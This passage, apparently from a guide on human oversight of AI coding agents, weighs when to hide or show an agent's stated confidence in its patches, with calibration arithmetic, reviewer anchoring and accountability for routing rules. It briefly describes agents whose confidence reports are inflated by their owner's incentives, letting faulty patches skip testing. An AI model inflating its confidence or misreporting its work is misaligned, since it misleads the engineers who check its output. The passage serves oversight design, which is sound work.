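| 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 70% | 50% | 90% | 70% |

Both corrected figures are right on average, but in the fragile module, patches with the higher figure are less likely to succeed. If the team has enough results, it should calculate separate corrections for the two kinds of patch. Otherwise, the engineer needs to know that the figure is an average over both.

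### Conditions for hiding an agent's report

*Poor discrimination.* Reports like Agent C's, which never change the engineer's best choice, can't improve her decisions. The team should show her the base rate for similar tasks instead of the individual report. If her time became cheaper or failures became more expensive, the same reports might become useful.

The report should be hidden when the team has no record of the agent's results on similar work. Without one, nobody can tell whether a stated 90% means a success rate of 85% or 35%, and most people will take the number close to face value. The team can record a new agent's reports without displaying them until it has enough results. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 known outcomes at one level of confidence, though a logistic correction would need fewer at each level. Until then, the success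 rate of comparable agents is a better guide, provided the team shows where it comes from.

*Strong incentives to inflate.* If the agent's owner earns more when people delegate, a high report may reflect that incentive more than the agent's chance of success. Hiding the number from the engineer is not enough if software still uses it to decide which patches skip testing, because inflated confidence will let faulty patches through and nobody will see the claim that let them pass. The team should also stop using the number for routing, or reward the agent for accurate confidence, judged on work whose outcomes the team checks regardless of what the agent reports.

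A second opinion is worth less if the reviewer has already seen the first. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods: showing people an AI's advice, and collecting human and AI judgements separately, with a second person deciding when they disagreed. The second method was more accurate in every dataset, because people who saw the advice couldn't tell well enough when it was wrong.

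Suppose two people and an AI each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. One person and the AI answer every question, and the second person decides when they disagree. The first person and the AI are both right on 49% of questions and disagree on 42%. The second person settles 70% of those disagreements correctly, so accuracy rises to 78%. This requires a second reviewer on 42% of the questions. If the AI's report makes the first person more likely to adopt its answer, they will disagree less often, and more of the AI's mistakes will go unchallenged.

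Hiding the report also helps keep the record used to correct the agent's stated confidence accurate. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in each of 100 patches, and 50 are faulty. A reviewer who finds every faulty patch records a success rate of 50%, but one who sees the "90%" may stop looking sooner, find only 30 of them, and record 70%. The next correction will then be 20 points too generous. Reviewers should therefore not see the report, at least during the randomly chosen checks that feed the record.

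If none of these conditions holds, there is a good case for showing a corrected figure, especially when a person makes every decision. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding a calibrated assessment did the most harm in that situation.

### Lost information and accountability

Hiding a report can deprive the engineer of evidence. Even a weak signal might help her when combined with something only she knows, and a team that judges it useless may be wrong. Hiding it also changes who is responsible. If software ships a patch untested because of a score she never saw, she can't explain the decision or reasonably take the blame for it.

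The concern about information is weaker if the team only delays the report. The team can log every report and let the engineer open it after she has recorded her own judgement. It can also show reports on a random share of tasks, and stop hiding them if the engineer does better with them.

Letting users ask for the report may work better than showing it automatically. In two user studies, Giacchetta and colleagues compared a policy that chose when to show people a prediction with letting people choose. The policy did as well or better, but its advantage varied between tasks. Their analysis suggests one reason is that people followed predictions less when they appeared automatically than when they had asked for them. Following a requested prediction more closely helps only if the prediction is good, because people may also follow a misleading report more closely when they have asked for it.

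For accountability, the team should name whoever sets the routing threshold, because that person decides which work goes unchecked. The team should also record the rule, the score and the outcome for each task. The engineer should know that a score affects what reaches her and be able to send any patch for testing. Displaying the score wouldn't guarantee accountability, because if she expects blame for overruling it, she may follow it to protect herself, as in the model by McLaughlin and Spiess.

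A team that hides an agent's confidence should still show the agent's statements about what it did and didn't do. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, an agent's admission that it had left files unread was a good reason to check its work further. Similarly, if an agent reports "I could not run the login tests", the engineer knows which tests to run, whatever probability the agent attaches to its patch.
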